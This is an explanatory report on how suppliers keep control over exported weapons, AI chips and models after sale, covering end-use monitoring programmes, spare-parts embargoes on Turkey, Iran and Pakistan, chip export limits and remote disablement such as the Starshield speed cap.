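# Supplier control over exported AI and hardware, from end-use monitoring to remote disablement

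## What can a supplier control after a sale?

Governments and companies that sell sensitive technology abroad, such as weapons, machine tools, computer chips or AI models, usually try to keep some control over it after delivery. These suppliers may want to know where the item is and what the buyer does with it, and may want a way to stop it from working. How much they can do depends largely on how much of the system the buyer possesses.

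A year after a rifle is sold, the buyer has the complete weapon, can get ammunition elsewhere and can fire it without the seller's approval. The seller still has a signed promise about its use and perhaps the right to inspect it. The buyer of a fighter jet such as the American F-35 depends far more on the supplier, because the jet needs spare parts, repairs, software updates and data for as long as it flies. If the supplier withholds them, the buyer's jets can still fly at first, but over months fewer of them can.

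Much like a rifle, the chips that companies now buy to train and run AI models work without anyone's continuing permission. A chip that a smuggler has resold computes as well as one that stayed in its approved data centre. The maker can stop providing software support, which hurts the owner, but the chip keeps running. By contrast, an AI model that customers use over the internet stays on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can still refuse requests a year after the sale.

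### Six kinds of control

Suppliers have six kinds of control to choose from. The list runs from the least continuing power for the supplier to the most.

1. Written end-use promises. The buyer signs an undertaking about who will hold the item and for what purpose. A company that wants to export significant military equipment from the United States for good must file form DSP-83 with its licence application, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and on that form the foreign buyer promises not to resell the item outside the named country without the State Department's written approval.
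2. Inspections. Officials check that the approved user has the item and puts it to the approved use, a practice known as end-use monitoring. American officials abroad count the most sensitive arms by serial number, under the rules in DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a manual chapter from the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales between governments.
3. Withheld sustainment. The supplier cuts off the parts, repairs, updates and data that keep a system usable, often as part of a supplier embargo, which is a refusal to deliver anything further. In October 2022 the US government told Americans that they needed a licence for any work in support of advanced chip production in China, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank.
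4. Limits fixed before delivery. The supplier ships a version that can do less. After the United States restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China in 2022, the chip designer Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower ones.
5. Remote disablement or remote degradation. From a distance, the supplier stops a delivered system (or a service it needs), or reduces what the system can do. In October 2026 the satellite terminals on Ukrainian drones that use Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service, stopped working above about 160 kilometres per hour, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).
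6. Keeping the system and selling only its use. Customers send requests and receive results but never hold the thing itself. OpenAI sells the use of ChatGPT this way.

One product can be subject to several of these controls at once, such as a fixed limit and a kind of inspection. Some American licences for machine tools restricted the tool to certain work and required the buyer to print a record of what the tool was doing and send it to the US government, according to current and former officials interviewed for CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*.

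Limits fixed before delivery fit a little awkwardly in the ranking, since the supplier does nothing more once the item ships. They rank above withholding parts because they apply from the first day and stay with the item, so they restrict a thief as much as the buyer.

A kill switch is a built-in feature designed to let someone other than the owner stop a system on command, though people often use the term for any of the stronger controls. A lack of spare parts can ground a jet, but that is not a kill switch. The difference matters to a buyer, who can stockpile parts but can do little about a hidden command.

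The source of the speed cap on Starshield is disputed. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, denied responsibility for the cap and has said that the use of Starshield is up to the US government. According to President Zelensky, SpaceX denied that any restriction was in place, but two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook in November that there was one. A company may have the technical means to restrict a product while a government has the legal power to order the restriction, and the buyer may never learn who decided.

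### Chips, firmware, weights and cloud access

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once, as training a model on data and then running it both require. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), and the companies that build the largest models connect many thousands of them in data centres.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its basic behaviour, such as its speed and power draw. The manufacturer writes it, and an owner can usually load only versions that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. After the sale, the manufacturer could therefore issue a new version that makes the chip report its approximate location, or slows it down unless it receives a signed, expiring permission called an operating licence. Engineers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, whether they are in the chip, its firmware or its server. An owner can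 try to avoid the new firmware by keeping the old version, which is one reason some designers would rather build the function into the silicon. Enforcement through the hardware itself remains largely theoretical, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it and, with enough chips, run the model without the developer. The developer of an open-weight model offers that file for download. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples. After release, the developer has less control over the model than a rifle seller has over a rifle, since there may not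 even be a list of customers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through an app or an API, a software interface that sends a request to the model and returns the answer. A limit on who may use the model is a model access control.

Cloud access means renting computers over the internet. The chips stay in the cloud company's data centre, so the renter has no chip to smuggle, and the company can close the renter's account. But many cloud companies buy exported chips themselves, and they can rent them to customers whom the exporting government would not have allowed to buy them.

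### Who does what in the United States

American law divides responsibility for monitoring exports by type of goods and, for weapons, also by type of sale. In a Foreign Military Sale, the US government makes the agreement with the foreign government, and the Defense Department monitors the weapons afterwards under its Golden Sentry programme. An American company that sells weapons directly needs a State Department licence, and the State Department does the monitoring under its Blue Lantern programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2020) describes this division.

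Most goods under Golden Sentry, including ordinary rifles and aircraft, get routine checks. Staff must make some observations at least once a quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. Items whose loss would do unusual harm get enhanced checks, which include serial-number inventories and inspections of storage sites. DSCA's grounds for enhanced checks are that an item could give away an American military advantage, contains sensitive cryptography, or is easy to carry and hide, which makes it useful to terrorists, as with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

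The State Department decides how to respond to a suspected breach but relies mainly on Defense Department staff to detect one. After a substantial violation, the law bars further sales and deliveries to the buyer, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. This penalty does not disable weapons the buyer already has. The president can allow cash sales and earlier orders to continue by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm American security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding the buyer in violation.

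The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since March 2020, it has also handled commercial exports of most semi-automatic rifles, while the State Department has kept control of fully automatic ones, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The Treasury Department runs financial sanctions.

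The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of its control before a chip is exported. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now has officials review some chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed, and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment before export, though it may test only a sample. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

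Those last conditions apply to cloud access only through the chip buyer. BIS has no general control on cloud access, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses as something BIS regulations might one day cover. BIS did create a control on AI model weights in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026), BIS has since stopped enforcing the rule but has not formally rescinded it.

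Resale weakens a supplier's control. American export law still applies to the goods, so a foreign reseller who breaks the rules is liable to American penalties. But Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are liable for what a distributor's customers do only if they had "knowledge" of planned diversion, meaning the movement of an item to a user, place or use that the supplier did not approve. They must ask questions when a deal shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that following chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical without help from its government.

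### Keeping an item from others, or changing what the buyer does

A supplier may use a control to keep an item from third parties or to change the conduct of the buyer it approved. Arguments over whether a control works often mix up these two aims, but American arms law separates them. GAO distinguishes transfer violations, in which the buyer passes the goods to someone unauthorised, from purpose violations, in which the buyer keeps the goods and misuses them. The law also penalises failure to guard the goods, which relates to the first aim because the usual fear is theft.

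GAO describes a case in which an American firearm licensed for one country ended up in a neighbouring one, where someone used it in a political assassination. That was a failure to keep a weapon from third parties. The dispute over Starlink and Starshield is about how the intended users used the terminals. The Ukrainian forces who had them were supposed to have them, but Musk complained that Ukraine had used a civilian service for lethal attacks.

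A control that helps prevent diversion can be useless against misuse by the buyer, and vice versa. Checking serial numbers may reveal that a rifle is missing, but it can't show whom soldiers shot at. Withholding spare parts puts strong pressure on a government that depends on them but hardly any on a smuggler, who never expected to receive them.

With AI chips, a buyer's own conduct is harder to separate from access by a third party. An approved company can keep every chip in its approved rack and rent the computing time to a barred military laboratory. A check on the chips' location would find nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify, using different methods for each.

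### Five questions for any control

Controls after a sale differ in whether the supplier learns of a breach, whether it can act, how soon the action takes effect, whether the buyer can get around it, and how much it reduces trust and sales. A control can do well on one of these and fail on another.

Breaches are hard to detect even with an inspection programme. For fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments to check out of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). This small share proves little by itself, because analysts try to pick the most worrying shipments. More troubling, of the 642 checks selected over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, 23 of those had never taken place, and managers learned this only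 from the audit.

A supplier that can detect a violation cannot necessarily stop it. Avellar and Grunewald say that their methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. A location check by ping could tell the supplier that a chip had moved but would leave it running. Such a check is one option in a bill still before Congress in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some makers of other equipment can both see by geolocation that a product is operating in Iran and shut it down, according to CSIS.

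Controls take effect at very different speeds. The penalty for a broken promise may not come until the buyer next wants something, and an embargo on parts starts to hurt when the buyer's stock runs low. A remote control can work immediately, which makes it attractive to the supplier but leaves the buyer no time to adapt. The Starshield cap took effect at once. According to The Insider, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, said that the armed forces had no warning and that the cap disrupted a number of missions.

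Buyers find ways around most controls. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and staged dummy servers for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Sometimes buyers don't need to cheat because the supplier set the limit too loosely. BIS concluded that the slower chips Nvidia sold to China after the 2022 controls were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of these slower chips, the H800, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023.

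A supplier can lose trust and sales over a control before anyone uses it. Several experts whom CSIS interviewed expected manufacturers to resist putting a tracking chip in their products if the US government might get access to the data. Buyers might accept such a chip only if the licence depended on it and no foreign maker offered an equivalent product without one.

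## How well do governments track the weapons they export?

Most governments that export arms rely mainly on the buyer's signed assurances. Germany and Switzerland inspect some weapons after delivery, but the United States does this on a much larger scale and publishes more about the results. Its two programmes, Blue Lantern for commercial sales and Golden Sentry for sales between governments, mostly check companies, paperwork and storerooms. They work less well during a war, and they reveal little about what an approved buyer does with a weapon once it leaves the storeroom.

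### What the buyer signs

Exporters call the buyer's signed promise an end-use certificate. In an American government-to-government sale, the promises are part of the sale agreement. According to DSCA's manual, the buyer promises to use the weapons only for their intended purpose, get written American consent before passing them on, guard them about as strictly as the US military would, and let American officials inspect them. For most weapons sold since late 1999, the agreement must also allow the United States to verify credible reports of unauthorised use.

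If a country wants to give American weapons to another country, the State Department first wants the recipient to give the same assurances that the first country gave, normally signed by the recipient's foreign ministry. If a defence ministry official signs instead, the American embassy must confirm in writing that the signature binds the whole government.

### Blue Lantern: checks on commercial sales

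The policy office of the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the Blue Lantern checks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A check can take place before State grants a licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. Staff at American embassies, sometimes including the military officers who handle government sales, carry out the checks. Before shipment, they mainly check that the foreign company exists, placed the order and can store the goods safely. After delivery, they check that the goods arrived and that the right people have them.

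State uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick many of the cases it checks. When a name on a licence application matches the list, an official reviews the match and may order a check. In fiscal year 2025 officials reviewed 173,514 matches and started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. These figures come from State's annual report to Congress, as summarised by the American trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. State closed more than 350 cases that year and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable.

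| Region | Share of checks started, 2025 | Unfavourable, 2024 | Unfavourable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 41.4% | 22% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 36.2% | 23% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 55.3% | 33% |
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 16.7% | 50% |

The jump in South and Central Asia is less alarming than it looks because it involves so few cases. The region had 4 percent of the 390 checks, or about 16, so a rate of 50 percent probably means about eight bad results. Europe's fall is based on many more cases. European buyers may have behaved better, or State may have chosen less suspicious buyers to check, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

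The most common reason for a bad result was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases, up from 32). Officials had damaging information about the party or thought it unreliable in 29 cases, could not confirm the order or the delivery in 20, could not confirm that the party existed in 9, and found no secure storage in 5. These add up to 118, but there were only about 95 bad results (27 percent of 350), so some cases must have had more than one reason.

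The 27 percent is the share of checks that came back bad, not the share of American arms that are diverted. Many checks take place before anything ships, so nothing could have been diverted yet, and a company that won't answer questions may just be badly run. The bigger problem is that checks target suspicious shipments. Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 consignments, of which 100 are crooked, and a good watch list picks out 300 for checking, including 80 of the crooked ones. About 27 percent of the checks would come back bad, although only 1 percent of the consignments are crooked. A better watch list would raise that percentage. The figure also leaves out the 20 crooked consignments that nobody checked.

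For the same reason, a lower share of unfavourable cases doesn't necessarily mean that diversion is less common. More than a third of cases were unfavourable in fiscal year 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, and a little under a third in 2021. State would also need to check a random sample of shipments to learn how common diversion is.

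After a bad result, the State Department can refuse the licence or return the application, remove the suspect party from a licence it has already granted, add the name to the watch list, or refer the case to its enforcement office. Most of these steps work best before delivery, because afterwards the party may lose its next order but still has the goods.

### Golden Sentry: checks on government sales

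American military staff posted at embassies do most of the checking for Golden Sentry. Routine checks catch problems largely by chance. According to GAO, an official on one such check noticed markings on some American vehicles suggesting that the buyer had moved them to a unit that was not supposed to have them.

Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. It covers weapons such as Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and Tomahawk cruise missiles, as well as portable night-vision devices. Since May 2026, DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) has required a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank to endorse each proposal to add an item to the list. The services must also review every year whether each item still belongs there, since every addition takes inspectors' time.

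For most of these items, American specialists must certify the buyer's storage site before delivery. The US military service that supplies the weapons sends their serial numbers to DSCA, which enters them in a database. Embassy staff then have 90 days to count the items by serial number, and must recount them at least every 365 days. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if he found a broken one, checked the missile for tampering. The buyer has to report each missile it fires or loses, so that the database doesn't keep listing it.

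DSCA also sends its own teams to grade both the embassy and the buyer, from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory". It publishes the schedule a year ahead and tells the embassy 90 days before a visit which weapons it wants to see, and the embassy coordinates the sites with the buyer. This gives a careless buyer ample time to fix problems. Faking a record is harder, because the inspectors have each missile's serial number and an identical missile from another depot would not match. When DSCA suspects a breach, its director can order a separate inspection of specific weapons at specific sites by a set date.

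### What follows a suspected violation

Embassy staff are supposed to report every potential violation to the State Department immediately. GAO examined what happened to incidents between January 2019 and February 2025. Its auditors analysed DSCA's list of incidents, spoke to the military staff at ten diplomatic posts and visited five countries. They also closely followed 12 incidents chosen for variety, so findings from those 12 can't be generalised to the rest.

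The list held 158 incidents. Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress. For more than 150 others, it had no record of deciding whether the law required it to report them. Of the 53 investigations still open, 23 were more than three years old. The other 105 were closed, 43 of them without a recorded finding.

In one serious incident, State learned in April 2022 that an adversary had obtained American weapons, including an anti-tank missile. DSCA's list gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. While the 12 incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved.

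The list records suspected violations, many of which may be trivial. A hole in a fence counts as a potential security violation, and so might a weapon that a soldier carelessly lost in combat. The State Department had not told embassy staff which incidents to report, so they used their own judgement. Staff in four countries said they might ask the buyer to fix a problem, such as the wrong lock on a storage door, before reporting it. A Defense Department official said staff might also not report badly stored night-vision devices, to avoid disturbing relations with the buyer. The list therefore probably includes many minor incidents and omits some major ones, so nobody can calculate a violation rate from it.

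The State Department sometimes acts. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused aid to the country and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. In another case, it confirmed that a buyer had flown American fighter jets from bases that the United States had not approved. The department agreed to GAO's recommendations, which included written procedures for investigating and reporting incidents.

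### Overdue inventories in Ukraine and Israel

Serial-number monitoring depends on inspectors being able to travel to a warehouse and find the weapon there, and in Ukraine neither was certain. The American embassy in Kyiv closed around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its military staff could not do the required counts until July, when they began checking some weapons at transit hubs outside Ukraine. They resumed limited counts inside the country by October.

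The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of 2 June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of weapons sent to Ukraine that required enhanced monitoring, or 59 percent by value. The evaluators blamed too few staff, travel restrictions, an unreliable database and the lack, until December 2022, of any procedure for monitoring in a war zone. They did not examine whether any weapons had been diverted, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

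"Overdue" means only that nobody recorded a count in time, though press reports and politicians often treated the billion dollars' worth of overdue weapons as missing. If a Ukrainian soldier receives a Javelin in April 2022, fires it at a tank a week later, and nobody writes down the serial number, the missile becomes overdue in July and stays overdue permanently. A Javelin sold on the black market would look the same in the database.

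The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of items overdue for inventory fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024, even though the total value of the weapons had risen to about $2.6 billion. About two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, when its forces were not recording missile firings by serial number. More than half of the items with no inventory record were expendable, mostly Javelins and Stingers, and the evaluation concluded that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them.

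Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own reports. Since December 2022, DSCA has let buyers in war zones count their own weapons, sometimes with barcode scanners, under a plan that the United States approves first. Ukraine sends in the results every quarter, and American staff compare them with the database. Missiles that Ukraine reports as fired come off the overdue list. This makes the records much more complete, but it also means that the United States relies partly on Ukraine to inspect its own weapons.

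The comparison turned up 421 items that Ukraine had listed as lost, destroyed or used up but later found it still had. It also turned up weapons that were in Ukraine but not in the American database, including some donated by third countries. The evaluators found no inventory data for 30 percent of the items donated by third countries, partly because the State Department could approve a donation without anyone telling the American staff responsible for Ukraine.

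By mid-2026 the Defense Department had still found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of U.S. weapons sent to Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). After more than four years and a great deal of scrutiny, that is real evidence, but it is weaker than an inspector's count because so much of it depends on what Ukraine reports. The official definition of illicit diversion also excludes weapons that Russian troops capture. Russian engineers can learn as much from a captured missile as from a stolen one, so the United States may lose technology without any recorded diversion.

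The problem isn't limited to Ukraine. Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, reported an inspector general's finding that the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the enhanced-monitoring items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Between October 2023 and April 2024, American officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because much of the equipment was already in use. The auditors also blamed a shortage of staff. The war can't explain why almost a third of the items lacked proper records before it began.

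### Yemen and misuse by the approved buyer

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were approved buyers of American weapons when they began bombing Yemen in March 2015. In August 2018 an air strike by their coalition hit a school bus in northern Yemen and killed dozens of children. Weapons experts consulted by CNN identified the bomb from its fragments as an American-made, laser-guided Mk 82. As far as anyone knows, no one had diverted the bomb, and the country that dropped it had bought it legally.

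In 2022 GAO reported on American military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which totalled at least $54.6 billion from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. Several reports had described extensive harm to civilians from the two countries' attacks in Yemen, but the Defense Department had reported no incidents of possible unauthorised use of American equipment there, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any.

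Golden Sentry could hardly have produced a different result, because a dropped bomb counts as correctly accounted for in the inventory regardless of what it hit. The list of items that require enhanced monitoring in the 2024 Ukraine evaluation does not include laser-guided bombs of this type, so they would ordinarily have received only routine checks. GAO concluded in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to find weapons used for unauthorised purposes, and two years later the Defense Department was still working with State on a study of the question.

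Using a weapon for an unauthorised purpose is also harder to define than losing one. American law allows buyers to use the weapons for internal security and legitimate self-defence, among other things, and Saudi Arabia said it was defending Yemen's recognised government at that government's request. To call a particular strike a violation, officials would need to know what the pilot was aiming at and what the commanders knew, and then accuse an important customer. Vague contracts make this harder. In one case GAO examined, State decided that the suspicious use of an aircraft was not a violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited its use.

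Outsiders can sometimes find what inspectors miss, as CNN did with the bomb fragments. CNN also reported in 2019 that the coalition had passed American armoured vehicles to militias in Yemen. DSCA's list drew 12 of its 158 incidents from news stories and social media. In 2023 State set up a separate process for reports that a buyer had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials establish whether an American weapon was involved, consider whether the buyer broke its agreement, and then decide on a response. This process at least starts with the attack, where the evidence is, but it depends on someone reporting the attack.

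### Supercomputers under guard

The closest older parallel to exported AI chips is the supercomputer, which could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. In the 1980s India asked to buy a powerful supercomputer from Cray, the leading American maker, to predict the monsoon. After long negotiations, the Reagan administration offered a smaller model, the X-MP/14. India's weather service received it at the end of the decade on condition that it not be used for weapons work.

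Safeguards on such sales typically required guards at the site, a limited list of users, logs of who ran what, and access for inspectors. These were easier to enforce because a country might have only one such computer, which filled a room. It also needed constant maintenance by the manufacturer's engineers, so the supplier often had its own people beside the machine. Unlike a check on a missile, the logs could show something about how the buyer used the computer. No misuse of the Indian Cray became public. Being refused the larger model helped persuade India to build its own supercomputers, and the first was running by 1991.

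By the mid-1990s companies could sell quite powerful computers to buyers in Russia, China and India without a licence, as long as they judged the buyers to be civilian. Some companies misjudged their buyers. Silicon Graphics sold machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in 1996, and a Sun Microsystems computer ended up at a Chinese military institute, which later returned it.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the official measure of speed) to those countries and others in the same risk group. The Commerce Department then had to check on every one after it arrived. GAO reported in 1998 that the checks could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and that some governments, including China's, had not allowed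 them. China agreed to some visits that year but kept considerable influence over when and where they took place.

Meanwhile, ordinary computers were catching up with the limit. One processor of the Cray X-MP could do roughly 200 million calculations a second. In 1999 Apple began selling a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that it advertised as capable of more than a billion. The G4 was fast enough to fall under the export restrictions, which Congress had written to protect nuclear secrets. Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer.

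Buyers could also link many slower computers together, and GAO concluded in 2000 that a speed limit on each machine was therefore ineffective. Presidents Clinton and Bush kept raising the speed above which an export needed a licence. By January 2002 it had reached 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the figure in the 1997 law.

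## What happens when a supplier withholds parts, ammunition or data?

India's Cray supercomputer needed its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running, and an advanced weapon needs at least as much help from the country that sold it. A supplier that objects to something the buyer has done can therefore respond by cutting off that help, without needing access to the weapon. These cut-offs usually weaken the buyer's forces, but they are much less likely to get the buyer to do what the supplier wants.

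### Why weapons decay

A fighter jet contains thousands of parts that wear out at different rates. Tyres last for a limited number of landings, and turbine blades for a limited number of flying hours. The explosive cartridges that fire an ejection seat expire on a fixed date even if the jet never flies, and the batteries and rocket fuel inside missiles also age in storage. Many worn parts go back to the manufacturer for repair, so some of the buyer's spares will probably be in the supplier's country when an embargo starts.

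Ammunition is simpler, because each missile fired reduces the stock by one. Data can lose its value fastest. The position of an enemy column is worth little after a few hours, so nobody can stockpile it, though the files listing the radars an F-35 is likely to encounter stay useful for longer.

The more a buyer flies its aircraft, the faster it uses up its spare parts. Suppose an air force has 40 jets, each flying 15 hours a month, and a certain fuel pump lasts 500 hours on average. The fleet flies 600 hours a month and wears out about 1.2 pumps. If the air force has twelve spare pumps when an embargo begins, it can replace worn-out pumps for ten months. After that, slightly more than one jet a month stops flying. Halving flying hours would make the pumps last twice as long but would also halve the pilots' practice.

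Mechanics can also strip some jets to keep others flying, which air forces call cannibalisation. Suppose a fleet of 40 jets is short of ten kinds of part, and three of each kind have failed with no replacement. Failures on 30 different jets would ground all 30, but mechanics can swap parts until all the gaps are in the same three jets, leaving 37 able to fly. The number of idle jets then depends only on the scarcest part. This works very well at first, but it takes a lot of labour, mechanics break some parts while removing them, and the scarcest part keeps getting scarcer.

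Besides using its own stocks, a buyer can try to get parts from smugglers, other countries that operate the same weapon, or its own factories. Local workshops can usually make seals and brake pads, but turbine blades and radar components are much harder. Other countries may have spares, but they have normally promised the supplier not to pass them on without permission.

Changing to a different weapon takes longer. A government that wants another supplier needs money, a willing seller and crews who can learn the new system, according to *If we don’t sell it, someone else will*, a 2023 brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The government also risks losing the parts for the old weapons it still operates.

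### Turkey, Iran and Pakistan lose their American parts

In the summer of 1974 Turkish troops invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by Greece's military government. They used American weapons supplied mainly for self-defence. Over President Ford's objections, Congress stopped military aid and arms sales to Turkey from 5 February 1975. The ban held up even equipment that Turkey had already paid for.

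Turkey's forces relied almost entirely on American equipment, and within months of the ban, shortages of parts were grounding aircraft. European allies gave some help, and Italy delivered new fighters, an American design that it built under licence. In July 1975 Turkey retaliated by halting American operations at bases on its territory, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress relaxed the ban that October and ended it in 1978, at President Carter's urging.

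The US arms embargo hurt Turkey, but Turkish troops stayed in Cyprus, and about a week after the embargo began the Turkish Cypriots proclaimed their own state. The United States lost the use of its listening posts in Turkey for about three years. Congress lifted the embargo partly because a weak Turkish army was bad for NATO, to which both countries belonged.

Iran had a harder time finding stopgaps. Between 1976 and 1978 the Shah's government received 79 F-14s, among the most advanced fighters of the time, and fewer than 300 of the long-range Phoenix missiles designed for them. President Carter stopped the supply of parts in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Only the United States also flew the F-14, so Iran had no friendly air force to borrow from.

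When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, many of Iran's F-14s could not fly. Estimates of how many still could range from fewer than ten in some American accounts to several dozen in those of Iranian pilots. Mechanics took parts from the worst aircraft, smugglers bought parts abroad, and engineers made what they could. To save missiles, crews sometimes kept an F-14 well behind the fighting and used its powerful radar to direct other jets. In 1985 and 1986 the United States broke its own embargo by secretly selling Iran missiles and parts for air defence batteries, hoping to free Americans held in Lebanon.

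After the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had many of them shredded so that no parts could reach Iran. Iran still had some F-14s in June 2025, when Israel destroyed at least two of them on the ground. Keeping them that long took impressive maintenance, and it shows how slowly an embargo on parts can work.

It is harder to say whether the embargo got the United States what it wanted. Carter had publicly offered to deliver equipment that Iran had already paid for if it released the hostages. Iran released them in January 1981, but the final deal was mostly about Iranian money frozen in banks. Over the longer term the embargo did not change the Iranian government's policies. American officials came to value it mainly because it left Iran with far fewer working jets than it had bought.

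The United States withheld F-16s from Pakistan under the Pressler Amendment, a 1985 law that required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. President Bush declined to do so in October 1990. Pakistan already had 40 F-16s, and the American manufacturer built 28 more of those it had ordered after that date, which the US government stored in the Arizona desert. Pakistan paid about $650 million towards jets it never received.

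Pakistan's existing F-16s were affected less than Iran's F-14s, partly because the Bush administration at first let American companies sell some spare parts commercially. Pakistan flew the jets less and bought second-hand Mirages from Australia and France. It also bought Chinese fighters and began developing a new one with China. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Later that year, the United States settled the dispute over the stored jets, partly in cash and partly in goods such as wheat.

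Withholding the F-16s may have undermined the law's purpose, since a country with a weak air force has more reason to want nuclear weapons. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, so it lifted the sanctions and eventually sold Pakistan new F-16s.

### Cutting off a future system: the F-35 and the drone cameras

Turkey's next dispute with Washington was over F-35 jets that had not yet reached Turkey. Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100. It then bought the Russian S-400 air defence system. American officials feared that the system's radars, operating near the F-35, would help Russia learn how to detect the jet. The United States removed Turkey from the programme when the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and added sanctions in 2020.

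The F-35s that Turkey had formally accepted never left the United States, so no Turkish squadron lost any aircraft. Turkey instead lost future aircraft and manufacturing work. Turkish companies had an estimated six to seven percent of the industrial work on the F-35 and made more than 900 of its components, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). The Pentagon also depended on these companies, so it had to find other manufacturers for the components and did not phase out most of the Turkish contracts until 2022.

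Turkey looked for substitutes. In 2024 it won American approval to buy 40 new F-16s and upgrade 79 old ones, though that deal has moved slowly. It also agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons, after Germany resisted an earlier attempt to buy up to 40. Turkey is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, but has had trouble securing engines for it.

In July 2026 President Trump said he would lift the sanctions on Turkey and might sell it F-35s (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of its S-400s. Turkey's defence minister reportedly told journalists that his government was prepared to give up ownership of the S-400s and wanted the matter settled before 2027.

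Nobody has yet named a country that will take the missiles. Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had dismissed the idea of Saudi Arabia taking them. The State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed, because American law forbids transferring F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400.

Turkey's removal from the F-35 program was meant to keep the jet away from a Russian radar in Turkish hands and to get Turkey to give up the S-400. It achieved the first aim at once, because that required nothing from Turkey. The second is still unmet after more than seven years. If Turkey does give up the S-400, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the punishment and how much to the renewed offer of the jets.

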